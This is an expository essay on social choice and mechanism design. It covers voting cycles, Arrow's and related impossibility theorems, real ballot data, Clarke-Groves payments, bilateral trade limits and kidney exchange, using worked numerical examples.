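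The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi thought that society should aim for the greatest average satisfaction of people's preferences, but that antisocial preferences shouldn't count. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He based morality on goodwill towards others, and thought that goodwill towards one person could never oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

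Excluding sadistic pleasure avoids some repugnant results. If 10,000 spectators each gain one point from watching a victim lose 5,000, the spectacle produces a net gain of 5,000 points in a simple sum. Some utilitarians prefer to count the sadists' pleasure and rely on the victim's pain to outweigh it, but this fails when the crowd is large enough.

It is hard to say which preferences are antisocial. In public goods games, resentment leads players to spend their own tokens on punishing free riders, and it can also be a fair response to injustice. Harsanyi could reply that society may still punish free riders to protect cooperation, without counting anyone's pleasure in the punishment as a benefit. Envy is harder to separate out, because a person who wants to be just ahead of the neighbours also wants them to be behind. A government that decides which preferences are malicious could also apply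 that label to its opponents' preferences.

Excluding preferences can also lead a system to count a change as an improvement when the person affected thinks it is worse. Upper, the village on the river, would refuse the full swap of land for water if it gave double weight to its spite. But a planner who counts only Upper's own goods would recommend the swap, because it raises Upper's total from 15 points to 20.

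Leaving spite out of the calculation also does not stop anyone from acting on it. Suppose a mildly spiteful Upper has swapped all its land for Lower's water. Upper could then flood the land without losing anything itself. Lower would fall from 20 points to 0, and Upper would rise from 0 to 20. To protect Lower, a court would have to threaten Upper with a penalty of more than 20 points, even if the planner disregards Upper's spite.

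### How many bad actors can a procedure survive?

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many dishonest participants some procedures can withstand. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some are traitors who send false messages. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

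In the smallest case, a commander has two lieutenants and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second reports having heard "retreat". Either the commander sent different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first can't tell which. With a third lieutenant, each can compare three reports and follow the majority, so the group can tolerate one traitor. Unforgeable signatures remove the requirement that more than two-thirds of the group be loyal, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said.

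A rule that requires everyone's consent is much more vulnerable to bad members, since one person can block it. In a committee of 12 people chosen at random, it can fail with one bad member, while a procedure with the two-thirds limit can fail only with at least four. The rates below are the three estimates of psychopathy, used only to give a sense of scale.

| Share of bad actors in the population | Chance of at least one in 12 | Chance of at least four in 12 |
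|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 13.5% | 0.001% |
| 4.5% | 42% | 0.15% |
| 12.9% | 81% | 5.8% |

Real committees are not random samples, and people who want to exploit a position may try harder to get it. A psychopath on a committee may have no reason to block a decision, but a veto is valuable to anyone who has such a reason. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any one deputy could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

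Requiring unanimity is the obvious way to ensure that a system produces only Pareto improvements, because anyone who expects to lose can refuse. But the same veto lets a spiteful member block a change because others would gain from it.

### When one person is enough

Requiring unanimity is much safer when the danger is that someone will act than when it is that someone will block action. Suppose one officer in 10,000 would launch a nuclear missile without orders. If a launch requires two randomly chosen officers with independent motives, the chance that both would do it is one in 100 million. The United States has long used a two-person rule for its nuclear weapons.

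In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain might have saved the plane, but he couldn't break through the cockpit door, which manufacturers had strengthened after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

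The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone still wanted to live in peace, some people would not, and each of their bombs could destroy a city.

The proportion of dangerous people then matters less than the number who have access to the weapon. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If 1,000 people could obtain it, the chance that at least one would use it is about 0.1%. If 10 million could obtain it, we would expect about ten to use it. They need not be psychopaths, since a person might act from despair, delusion or loyalty to a cause.

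Trying to identify them in advance would put many innocent people under suspicion. A test that caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 100,000 harmless people and miss one person who could destroy a city. Restricting the means is usually more practical, as governments do with enriched uranium, but in Bostrom's example they would have to restrict glass, metal and batteries, which people use every day.

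## What do the theorems about voting prove?

Even a group with no cheats or sadists needs a way to combine its members' preferences into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do this. Its best-known theorems show that no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, which can look like proof that the pessimist is right.

### A majority that goes round in circles

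Suppose a village can afford one project and its three councillors rank the options like this.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Clinic | School | Bridge |
| Emil | School | Bridge | Clinic |
| Farah | Bridge | Clinic | School |

Dora and Farah prefer the clinic to the school, and Dora and Emil prefer the school to the bridge. But Emil and Farah prefer the bridge to the clinic, so the majority preferences form a cycle instead of a ranking. Whichever project the council picks, two of the three councillors would prefer the same alternative.

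The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Theorists now call an option that beats every other option head to head a Condorcet winner, and this council doesn't have one. If the council votes on two projects and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

Cycles can arise only when there are three or more options. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes a 1952 proof by the mathematician Kenneth May that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in votes.

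### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had studied one voting method. The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any method could do better, and set out conditions that it should meet. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, they are:

- **Any preferences.** The procedure must work however people rank the options. One person can rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, so three people can produce 2,197 combinations.
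- **A consistent ranking.** The result must always be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, it must rank higher in the result.
- **No dictator.** There must be nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence.** The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

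Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except the one requiring a consistent ranking.

The council's preferences show why the conditions conflict. Suppose Dora and Emil together can outvote Farah. Both prefer the school to the bridge, so the school ranks above the bridge. If the clinic also ranks above the bridge, Dora has prevailed alone, because Emil and Farah both prefer the bridge to the clinic. If it doesn't, the clinic ranks below the school, and Emil has prevailed alone, because Dora and Farah both prefer the clinic to the school. Either way, one person has beaten the other two, and by independence that person will win on the same pair whenever the three divide over it in the same way.

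Power over one pair then gives a voter power over others. Suppose Dora can put the clinic above the bridge against everyone else's wishes. She ranks the clinic first, the bridge second and the school third, while Emil and Farah both put the bridge first. The group's ranking puts the clinic above the bridge because Dora does, and the bridge above the school because everyone does, so it must put the clinic above the school. This holds whichever way Emil and Farah rank those two, so Dora decides that pair too. Repeating the step for the remaining pairs shows that Dora is a dictator.

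The argument works for a society of any finite size. The unanimity condition means that everyone together can always prevail. Any group of two or more that can prevail contains a smaller group that can, so repeating this step leads to one person who can prevail alone.

### Strategic voting

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but voters can lie. With four candidates, the Borda count gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

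In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options could win under such a rule, then either the rule has a dictator or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem doesn't imply that voters will often find those situations. The voter who buried B needed to know how the other voters would vote, and those voters could have buried A in return. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that American ranked-choice elections were resistant to strategic voting in practice.

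### Sen's book

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with personal liberty. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene, and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

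If each man may decide what he reads, the book going unread must rank above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it must rank above the book going unread. Lewd reading it is then the best outcome. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so respecting both their liberty and their unanimous preference produces a cycle.

The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, liberty and unanimity would not conflict. Prude and Lewd could also sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, and both would be better off by their own standards. But someone would have to check that Prude was reading it, which would intrude on the private life that liberty is meant to protect. Sen's example is therefore a small version of the value conflicts in which people object to how strangers live. A society can't always let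 people control their own affairs and also follow everyone's wishes about how others should live.

### Dividing a fixed sum by majority vote

Now suppose the three councillors must divide 100 units of money among themselves, and each wants as much as possible. They start with a nearly equal split, and any of them may propose a change.

| Proposal | Dora | Emil | Farah | Who votes for the change |
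|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First change | 50 | 50 | 0 | Dora and Emil |
| Second change | 70 | 0 | 30 | Dora and Farah |
| Third change | 34 | 33 | 33 | Emil and Farah |

Three majority votes have brought them back to the division they started with. Any other division could also be overturned, because at least one person would have a share that the other two could take and split between them. Both would gain, so both would vote for the change. When three selfish people divide a fixed total by majority vote, therefore, no division is stable.

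The council can stop the cycling by allowing only one proposal and one vote, but this gives the proposer great power. With the nearly equal split as the fallback, Dora could offer Emil 34 units, keep 66 and leave Farah with nothing. Requiring unanimity would instead lock in any division that uses up the money, however unfair.

### What the theorems leave open

Riker, an American political scientist, read Arrow's theorem as a proof that democracy cannot carry out the will of the people. Sen drew the milder conclusion that rankings alone provide too little information for good collective choices. According to List, most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs between procedures and no longer treat the theorem as settling the matter.

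A good reason to side with Sen is that Arrow's theorem is about procedures that must handle every possible combination of preferences. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish an "Arrovian impossibility", where no single rule meets a requirement in every case, from an "impasse", where some particular case has no decision that meets it. A requirement can be impossible in the first sense without creating an impasse. If all three councillors ranked the clinic first, they would build it, even though Arrow's theorem would still be true.

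The theorems also don't measure how serious a conflict is. Three friends choosing a restaurant can have cyclical preferences and not care much where they eat. A country that votes on whether to permit assisted dying has only two options, so majority rule always gives an answer, but the losing side may regard the result as a moral disaster.

People may also accept an outcome that loses a majority vote. Emil and Farah might settle for the nearly equal split because they are tired of voting, because they think it fair, or because the money will disappear if they keep arguing. The proof assumes that each of them will vote for any proposal that brings them one more unit. It shows that majority voting alone can't keep the settlement in place.

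### Preferences along one line

The theorems also no longer apply when some combinations of preferences cannot arise. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well if people's preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, the same for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are.

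The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm. Warm wins two to one in a vote against either alternative. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, always wins such votes. Choosing the median favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. Papa, for example, can't make the porridge hotter by pretending to want it hotter than he does.

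Mama and Papa lose out in this stable outcome. The median voter gets exactly what they want, while voters at the ends may get something far from what they want, and how strongly they object doesn't change the result.

Many conflicts also don't fit on a line. Three strictly ranked options fit only if at least one of them is nobody's last choice, so that it can go in the middle. Each of the village's projects is somebody's last choice, and so is each of the three divisions of the 100 units. Arrow pointed out that people dividing a pie are likely to be selfish, so a procedure for them needn't work for people who want less. But assuming selfishness doesn't help majority voting here, because selfishness causes the cycle.

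### Counting how much people care

Another way out is to use the strength of people's preferences, which can be measured with gambles. Suppose Emil is indifferent between getting the bridge for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the school and a 10% chance of the clinic. If the school is worth 10 points to him and the clinic 0, the bridge is worth 9.

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that a council using such scores must rank the options by a weighted sum of the councillors' individual scores if two conditions hold. The first is that each councillor, and the council as a whole, has consistent preferences over gambles. The second is that the council's preferences agree with the councillors' whenever they are unanimous.

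| Project | Dora | Emil | Farah | Equal weights | Dora counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| School | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Bridge | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |

The cycle is gone, but the winner depends on the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply them. Equal weights, which look fair, assume that the gap between their best and worst projects matters equally to all the councillors. If Dora will die without a clinic and the other two are choosing between conveniences, a weight of two may be too low. Dora's choices between gambles can't settle this, because they reveal only how she compares the projects with one another. Sen proved that measuring each person's preferences on such a scale isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. Somebody also has to compare one person's gains with another's, which Arrow thought meaningless.

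Refusing to compare people's gains and losses also has a drawback. Suppose transferring money from Peter to Paul hurts Peter and pleases Paul. A procedure that uses only their rankings must treat the transfer the same way whether Peter is a millionaire or a beggar.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If two patients need one kidney equally, many people think it is fairer for a doctor to toss a coin than to give it to the first patient. But a weighted sum with equal weights gives both options the same score, because the expected total is the same.

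### Grades, lotteries and weaker conditions

Voters can also grade each option as, say, excellent, good or poor, and the option with the highest median grade wins. With an odd number of voters, this method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left such methods out. They work only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "poor" may be another's "good", a similar impossibility result holds.

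A lottery could settle the council's cycle by drawing one ballot and building that councillor's favourite, which gives each project a one-in-three chance. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter whose ballot is drawn does best by having named their true favourite. But if 1% of voters want something terrible, it has a 1% chance of happening in every draw. A compromise also can't win if nobody ranks it first, even if two factions each rank it a close second to their own plan. These problems are hard to avoid. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, any lottery that removes every reason to lie, and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, must work by drawing one voter and following their first choice.

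The remaining possibility is to weaken one of Arrow's conditions. One small change is to let ties be inconsistent, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A still beats C. Gibbard showed that the only procedures this permits are what he called "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the Polish parliamentary rule. In these, one option beats another whenever every member of a particular group prefers it, and each member can block any preference that goes against their own.

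Independence is probably the best condition to weaken. It requires that the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore in the American election of 2000 not depend on where voters placed Ralph Nader. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was on the ballot and was hardly irrelevant. The Borda count uses such information about other candidates, and so, in effect, does the standard way of training AI models on people's ratings, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. But the Borda count is vulnerable to strategic voting, and adding a candidate who is almost identical to an existing one can change who wins.

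### How often do real votes cycle?

If three voters ranked three options at random, their preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. With very many random voters, there would be no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options and 25% with five. Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often real ballots produce no Condorcet winner in *BallotRank*.

| Source of ballots | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share |
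|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 | 26% |

The online polls are typically small, so some of their missing winners are probably due to ties rather than cycles. American contests averaged 5 candidates and Scottish ones 7. With that many candidates, random voters would produce cycles far more often than voters in political elections do.

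The two American exceptions were both close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below, Arab would have beaten everyone. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the Minneapolis cycle might also have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates. In the Oakland election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first declared Resnick the winner because of a counting error, and later declared Hutchinson the winner instead.

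A voting rule can fail even when there is no cycle. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten each of his rivals head to head. But he had the fewest first preferences, so the count eliminated him first.

Cycles seem to be more common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many kinds of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. Overall, 86% of its cases had an option that strictly beat every other, but only 37% of the cases that ranked cities did. In another 28% of these, the best option tied with at least one rival.

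### Does discussion put people on one line?

One hopeful explanation for why cycles are rare is that people who discuss an issue come to see it in the same terms. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. The polls covered 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. Participants ranked the options before and after deliberating.

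For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along it. The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose from 52% to 80% when residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed whether towns should share tax revenue, an issue whose options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

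The gain was 14 points for the seven issues that had attracted the least public attention. There was no gain for the three that had attracted the most, perhaps because people had already talked about them a lot. The gain was also larger among participants who knew more about the issue by the end (15 points, compared with 5 among those who knew less). This suggests that people were learning, not only copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

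But participants did not come to agree about what to do. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, though the disagreements followed a single dimension more clearly than before.

The study is weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before deliberation, so the study could not show discussion producing a winner where there had been none. Discussion did change the winner on eight of the issues. It may also create cycles in some groups. In computer simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, it tended to do so among people strongly biased towards their own opinions.

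### Mild conflict or a narrow choice?

The rarity of cycles in the election figures shows that voters' rankings have a common structure, not that most political conflict is mild. People can share that structure and still hate each other. Two camps on the edge of civil war, for example, will never produce a cycle, because the larger camp wins every vote.

Some of that structure probably comes from parties. They decide which candidates reach the ballot, and voters can copy a whole ranking from politicians they trust. Australian parties hand out cards that suggest how to rank every candidate, and all 328 Australian contests had a Condorcet winner. The two American cycles arose where parties gave voters less help. The Oakland candidates had no party labels, and the three leaders in Minneapolis were a Democrat, a Green and a democratic socialist, who are hard to put in order from left to right.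 These two cases fit the explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

People also rarely vote directly on how to divide money. A candidate offers a budget as part of a package, and voters can't propose a version that takes a little from one group and gives it to two others. If they could, and cared mainly about their own shares, the councillors' problem would return. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when options differ in two or more ways, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other. Legislatures mostly avoid this by restricting who may propose a bill and the order in which members vote on amendments. These rules produce a decision, but they give groups that want a larger share a strong reason to fight over who writes the proposals.

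## Can payments and incentives reconcile people who hide what they want?

Anyone weighing how much people care about a decision has to ask them, and they may lie. A man who mildly dislikes a planned road can claim it would ruin his life, and nobody else can check. Economists call his knowledge of his own wishes private information. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a chosen outcome.

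Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) use a familiar example in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* to show how a rule can lead selfish people to a fair result. Two greedy people share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose first. The cutter makes the pieces equal because she expects to be left with any smaller piece.

Most collective decisions also depend on what people say they want. A rule is incentive-compatible if everyone does best by telling the truth. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that this is nearly impossible when voters submit only rankings and there are three or more options. Designers can also use payments to make exaggeration expensive.

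### A tax on changing the result

Suppose three neighbours are thinking of building a drain for 90 and splitting the cost equally. It is worth 60 to Gina, 35 to Hugo and 20 to Ines. Together they value it at 115, so building it would produce a net gain of 25. But Ines would lose 10, because her share of the cost would be 30.

If the three add up the values they report, Ines can try to stop the drain by claiming it would harm her, and Gina can reply by claiming it is worth 500. If they pay in proportion to what they report, all three have a reason to understate its value. Spiegel shows in *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* that splitting the cost equally also fails when two people must choose the size of a project, because both have a reason to misreport their tastes unless those tastes are identical.

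In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that no procedure could solve this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes the surprise when Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found one in the early 1970s. William Vickrey already had the basic idea in 1961, so economists call the procedure the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

In Clarke's version, each neighbour reports what the drain is worth to them and subtracts their share of the cost. They build the drain if these net values add up to more than zero. A person whose report changes the decision is called pivotal and pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others.

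| Neighbour | Value | Net value | Net value to the other two | Tax | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 60 | 30 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| Hugo | 35 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Ines | 20 | −10 | 35 | 0 | −10 |

The net values add up to 25, so the neighbours build the drain. Without Gina the total would be −5, so she is pivotal and pays 5.

Gina can't reduce this tax by lying. She pays 5 whether she claims a value of 60 or 600, and if she claimed less than 35, she would lose the drain. Ines could block the drain by claiming 20 points of harm, but she would then be pivotal and pay a tax of 35 to avoid a loss of 10. Each does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

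### What honesty costs

The neighbours can't keep Gina's tax. If Hugo and Ines shared it equally, Ines could claim that the drain was worthless to her, which would raise Gina's tax to 25 and Ines's half to 12.5. Ines would then end up 2.5 ahead instead of 7.5 behind. To keep everyone honest, the money has to leave the group, so the three keep only 20 of the 25 points they gained. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, found that a group can sometimes lose less money this way if people report one after another.

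Ines's loss is a more serious problem, because she would refuse to take part if she could. The Academy describes another version, in which each person pays the cost of the project minus the value that everyone else reports. Gina would pay 35, Hugo would pay 10 and Ines would receive 5. All three would still report honestly, and each would end up 25 points better off. But together they would pay only 40 of the drain's cost of 90. An outsider would have to supply the other 50, because each neighbour receives the whole gain of 25 and the drain produces that gain only once.

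Ideally, the neighbours would have a rule under which each does best by being honest, they build the project exactly when it is worth its cost, their payments cover that cost, and everyone is free to stay out. A rule can meet some of these conditions, but in general none meets all four.

In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell raises another objection to Clarke's version, that people may have to pay even when the group builds nothing. If the drain would flood Ines's garden and do her 15 points of harm, her net value would be −45 and the project would fail. She would then owe a tax of 35 for preventing the flood. Fryxell proposes an alternative for large populations whose government can levy taxes.

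People can also lie together, as Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Clarke Tax* notes. Suppose the drain is worth only 40 to Gina, 35 to Hugo and nothing to Ines, so it isn't worth building. If Gina and Hugo both claim 100, neither is pivotal, because either claim is enough to carry the decision. They get the drain without paying tax, and Ines pays 30 for a drain that is worth nothing to her.

The argument for honesty also assumes that people care only about their own results. In the original example, if Ines enjoyed seeing Gina lose money, she could claim the drain was worthless and raise Gina's tax from 5 to 25 at no cost to herself.

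*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Iba and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment comparing Clarke's method with letting people contribute what they liked. Under voluntary contributions, the group achieved more of the possible gains and fewer people ended up worse off. But the participants knew one another's payoffs, so the experiment left out the problem Clarke's method is meant to solve.

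### One buyer and one seller

The same clash arises when two people bargain over one object. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know what the object is worth to them, but know only how likely the other's possible values are. The two ranges of values overlap, and any value within them is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can then ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider adds money or somebody has to take part against their will.

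The theorem covers haggling, auctions and every other procedure, including those in which people lie. Suppose buyers and sellers shade their prices in some predictable way. A mediator could ask for their true values, shade the prices for them and reach the same result. Buyers and sellers would have no reason to lie to the mediator, who already shades their prices as well as they could themselves. This equivalence, which economists call the revelation principle, means that if full efficiency is impossible when everyone tells the truth, it is also impossible when people lie.

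In the standard example, the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When a deal is possible, the seller does best to ask 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer to offer 2*v*/3 + 1/12, provided the other also follows their formula. A seller with a cost of 0.4 then asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a sale would have produced a gain of 0.2.

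Under these strategies, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If they made every worthwhile trade, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6. With this procedure it is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) gives the chance of a sale as 28%, compared with 50% if they made every worthwhile trade. So they miss nearly half the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

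To secure the rest, an outsider would have to pay the pair an average of 1/6 per meeting, as much as the entire gain from trade. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, explains that the buyer and the seller will each be honest only if they receive the whole gain, but each trade produces that gain only once. The same reasoning applies to the drain.

The 84% figure is specific to this example. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always secures at least half the possible gains, and that in some cases it can't do better. The loss looks smaller if one also counts what the object is worth to a seller who keeps it. By that measure, the best procedure always achieves at least about 89% of the maximum, according to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026).

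The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade to happen.

Real traders may also depart from the best strategies. Crawford models beginners who assume that the other side names a price at random. They bargain so hard that they make a sale only 12.5% of the time. Traders who expect to meet such a beginner ask for less, and two such traders make a sale 35% of the time, more often than two perfectly rational traders would.

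### Larger groups

Having more traders helps, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale to a rival. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites a calculation that six buyers and six sellers can secure 99.3% of the possible gains when their values are spread evenly.

When everyone must share the same outcome, however, a larger group makes agreement harder. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that if people's values are private and independent, the chance of approving a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the change is worthwhile.

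Suppose a dam costs 20 per person, and each villager is equally likely to value it at 10 or 50. In a village of three, the dam is worth its cost of 60 if at least one person values it at 50. If only one does, she has a good reason to admit it, because otherwise the village won't build. In a village of 1,000, about 500 people will value the dam at 50, and only 250 need to for it to be worth building. One person's report then has almost no effect on the decision, so everyone claims a value of 10. The village can't get people to pay much more than 10 each, which is half of what the dam costs.

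The Academy suggests that this helps explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French ones, which needed unanimous consent. Farm productivity also grew faster in England than in France between 1600 and 1800. But many English commoners lost their grazing rights when landowners enclosed the fields, so dropping the unanimity requirement made changes easier partly by letting landowners act against the commoners' interests.

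### What the hopeful results assume

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a rule that makes it in people's interest to be honest, leads to efficient decisions and balances the budget. Under Clarke's method, honesty is a person's best choice whatever the others say, but under their rule it is the best choice only on average, when the others are honest too.

Under their rule, Gina receives a payment equal to the average benefit that her report brings the others, calculated from how likely their possible values are. Hugo and Ines fund the payment, but their contributions don't depend on their own reports, so contributing gives them no reason to lie. The rule assumes that everyone knows how likely the possible values are, and that people can't opt out, even though somebody like Ines may know in advance that she will lose. People who signed up before they knew which projects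 would arise could all expect to gain, but few people get to choose their government's rules that early.

Cramton and colleagues kept participation voluntary but changed who owns the object at the start. Suppose two heirs own equal shares of a house, and its value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both bid, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average bid. An heir who values the house at *v* does best to bid 2*v*/3 + 1/6. If one values it at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, they bid about 0.77 and 0.3, and the winner pays about 0.27 for the other's half. That half was worth 0.45 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser, so both gain.

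This works because neither heir knows whether she will end up buying or selling, so exaggerating in either direction can backfire. Both heirs use the same bidding formula, so the one who values the house more always bids higher. In the earlier example, some worthwhile trades failed because the seller added 1/4 and the buyer only 1/12. Each heir is sure to gain on average, but when their values are very close, the lower bidder may receive slightly less than her share was worth to her.

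No share can be too large, but the shares don't have to be equal. When values are spread evenly, an efficient and voluntary sale is possible for 58% of the ways to divide ownership between two partners, 93% with four partners and 99% with six. It is never possible when one person owns everything. The result assumes that each partner has enough cash to buy out the others. Pommey, in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, works out what is still possible when they don't.

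*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes a method that uses no money. Suppose Gina and Hugo must settle 100 small matters, and each cares strongly about half of them. If they took each matter separately, both would always claim to care strongly. If each may make that claim only 50 times, both will avoid wasting it on something trivial. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as the number of matters grows, the welfare lost in making people honest becomes negligible. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected an error in a definition but confirmed that the share of lies falls towards zero.

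The method requires many similar, independent decisions and a reliable estimate of how often people care strongly. It suits a couple choosing films, or perhaps a legislature with a long list of minor bills. It is less useful to a country voting once on whether to secede. Someone who cares about one issue above all others also gains little from winning the rest.

### Exchanging kidneys without money

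Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. Suppose Hugo can't donate to his wife and a stranger can't donate to her brother, but Hugo is a match for the brother and the stranger is a match for Hugo's wife. If they swap, both patients get a kidney.

American law forbids the sale of organs but allows kidney exchanges. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver designed a matching method that gives patients no reason to hide their preferences or the donors available to them. In the United States, exchanges now account for more than a thousand transplants a year, though about 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney.

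Hospitals still have a reason to hide information. A hospital can match its easy pairs itself and send only the difficult ones to a national exchange, even though an easy pair might allow more transplants there. In a 2019 study, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that hospitals arranged most exchanges themselves. They estimated that fixing this and related problems would increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%, but that it would require compulsory participation or better rewards for hospitals that submit their pairs.

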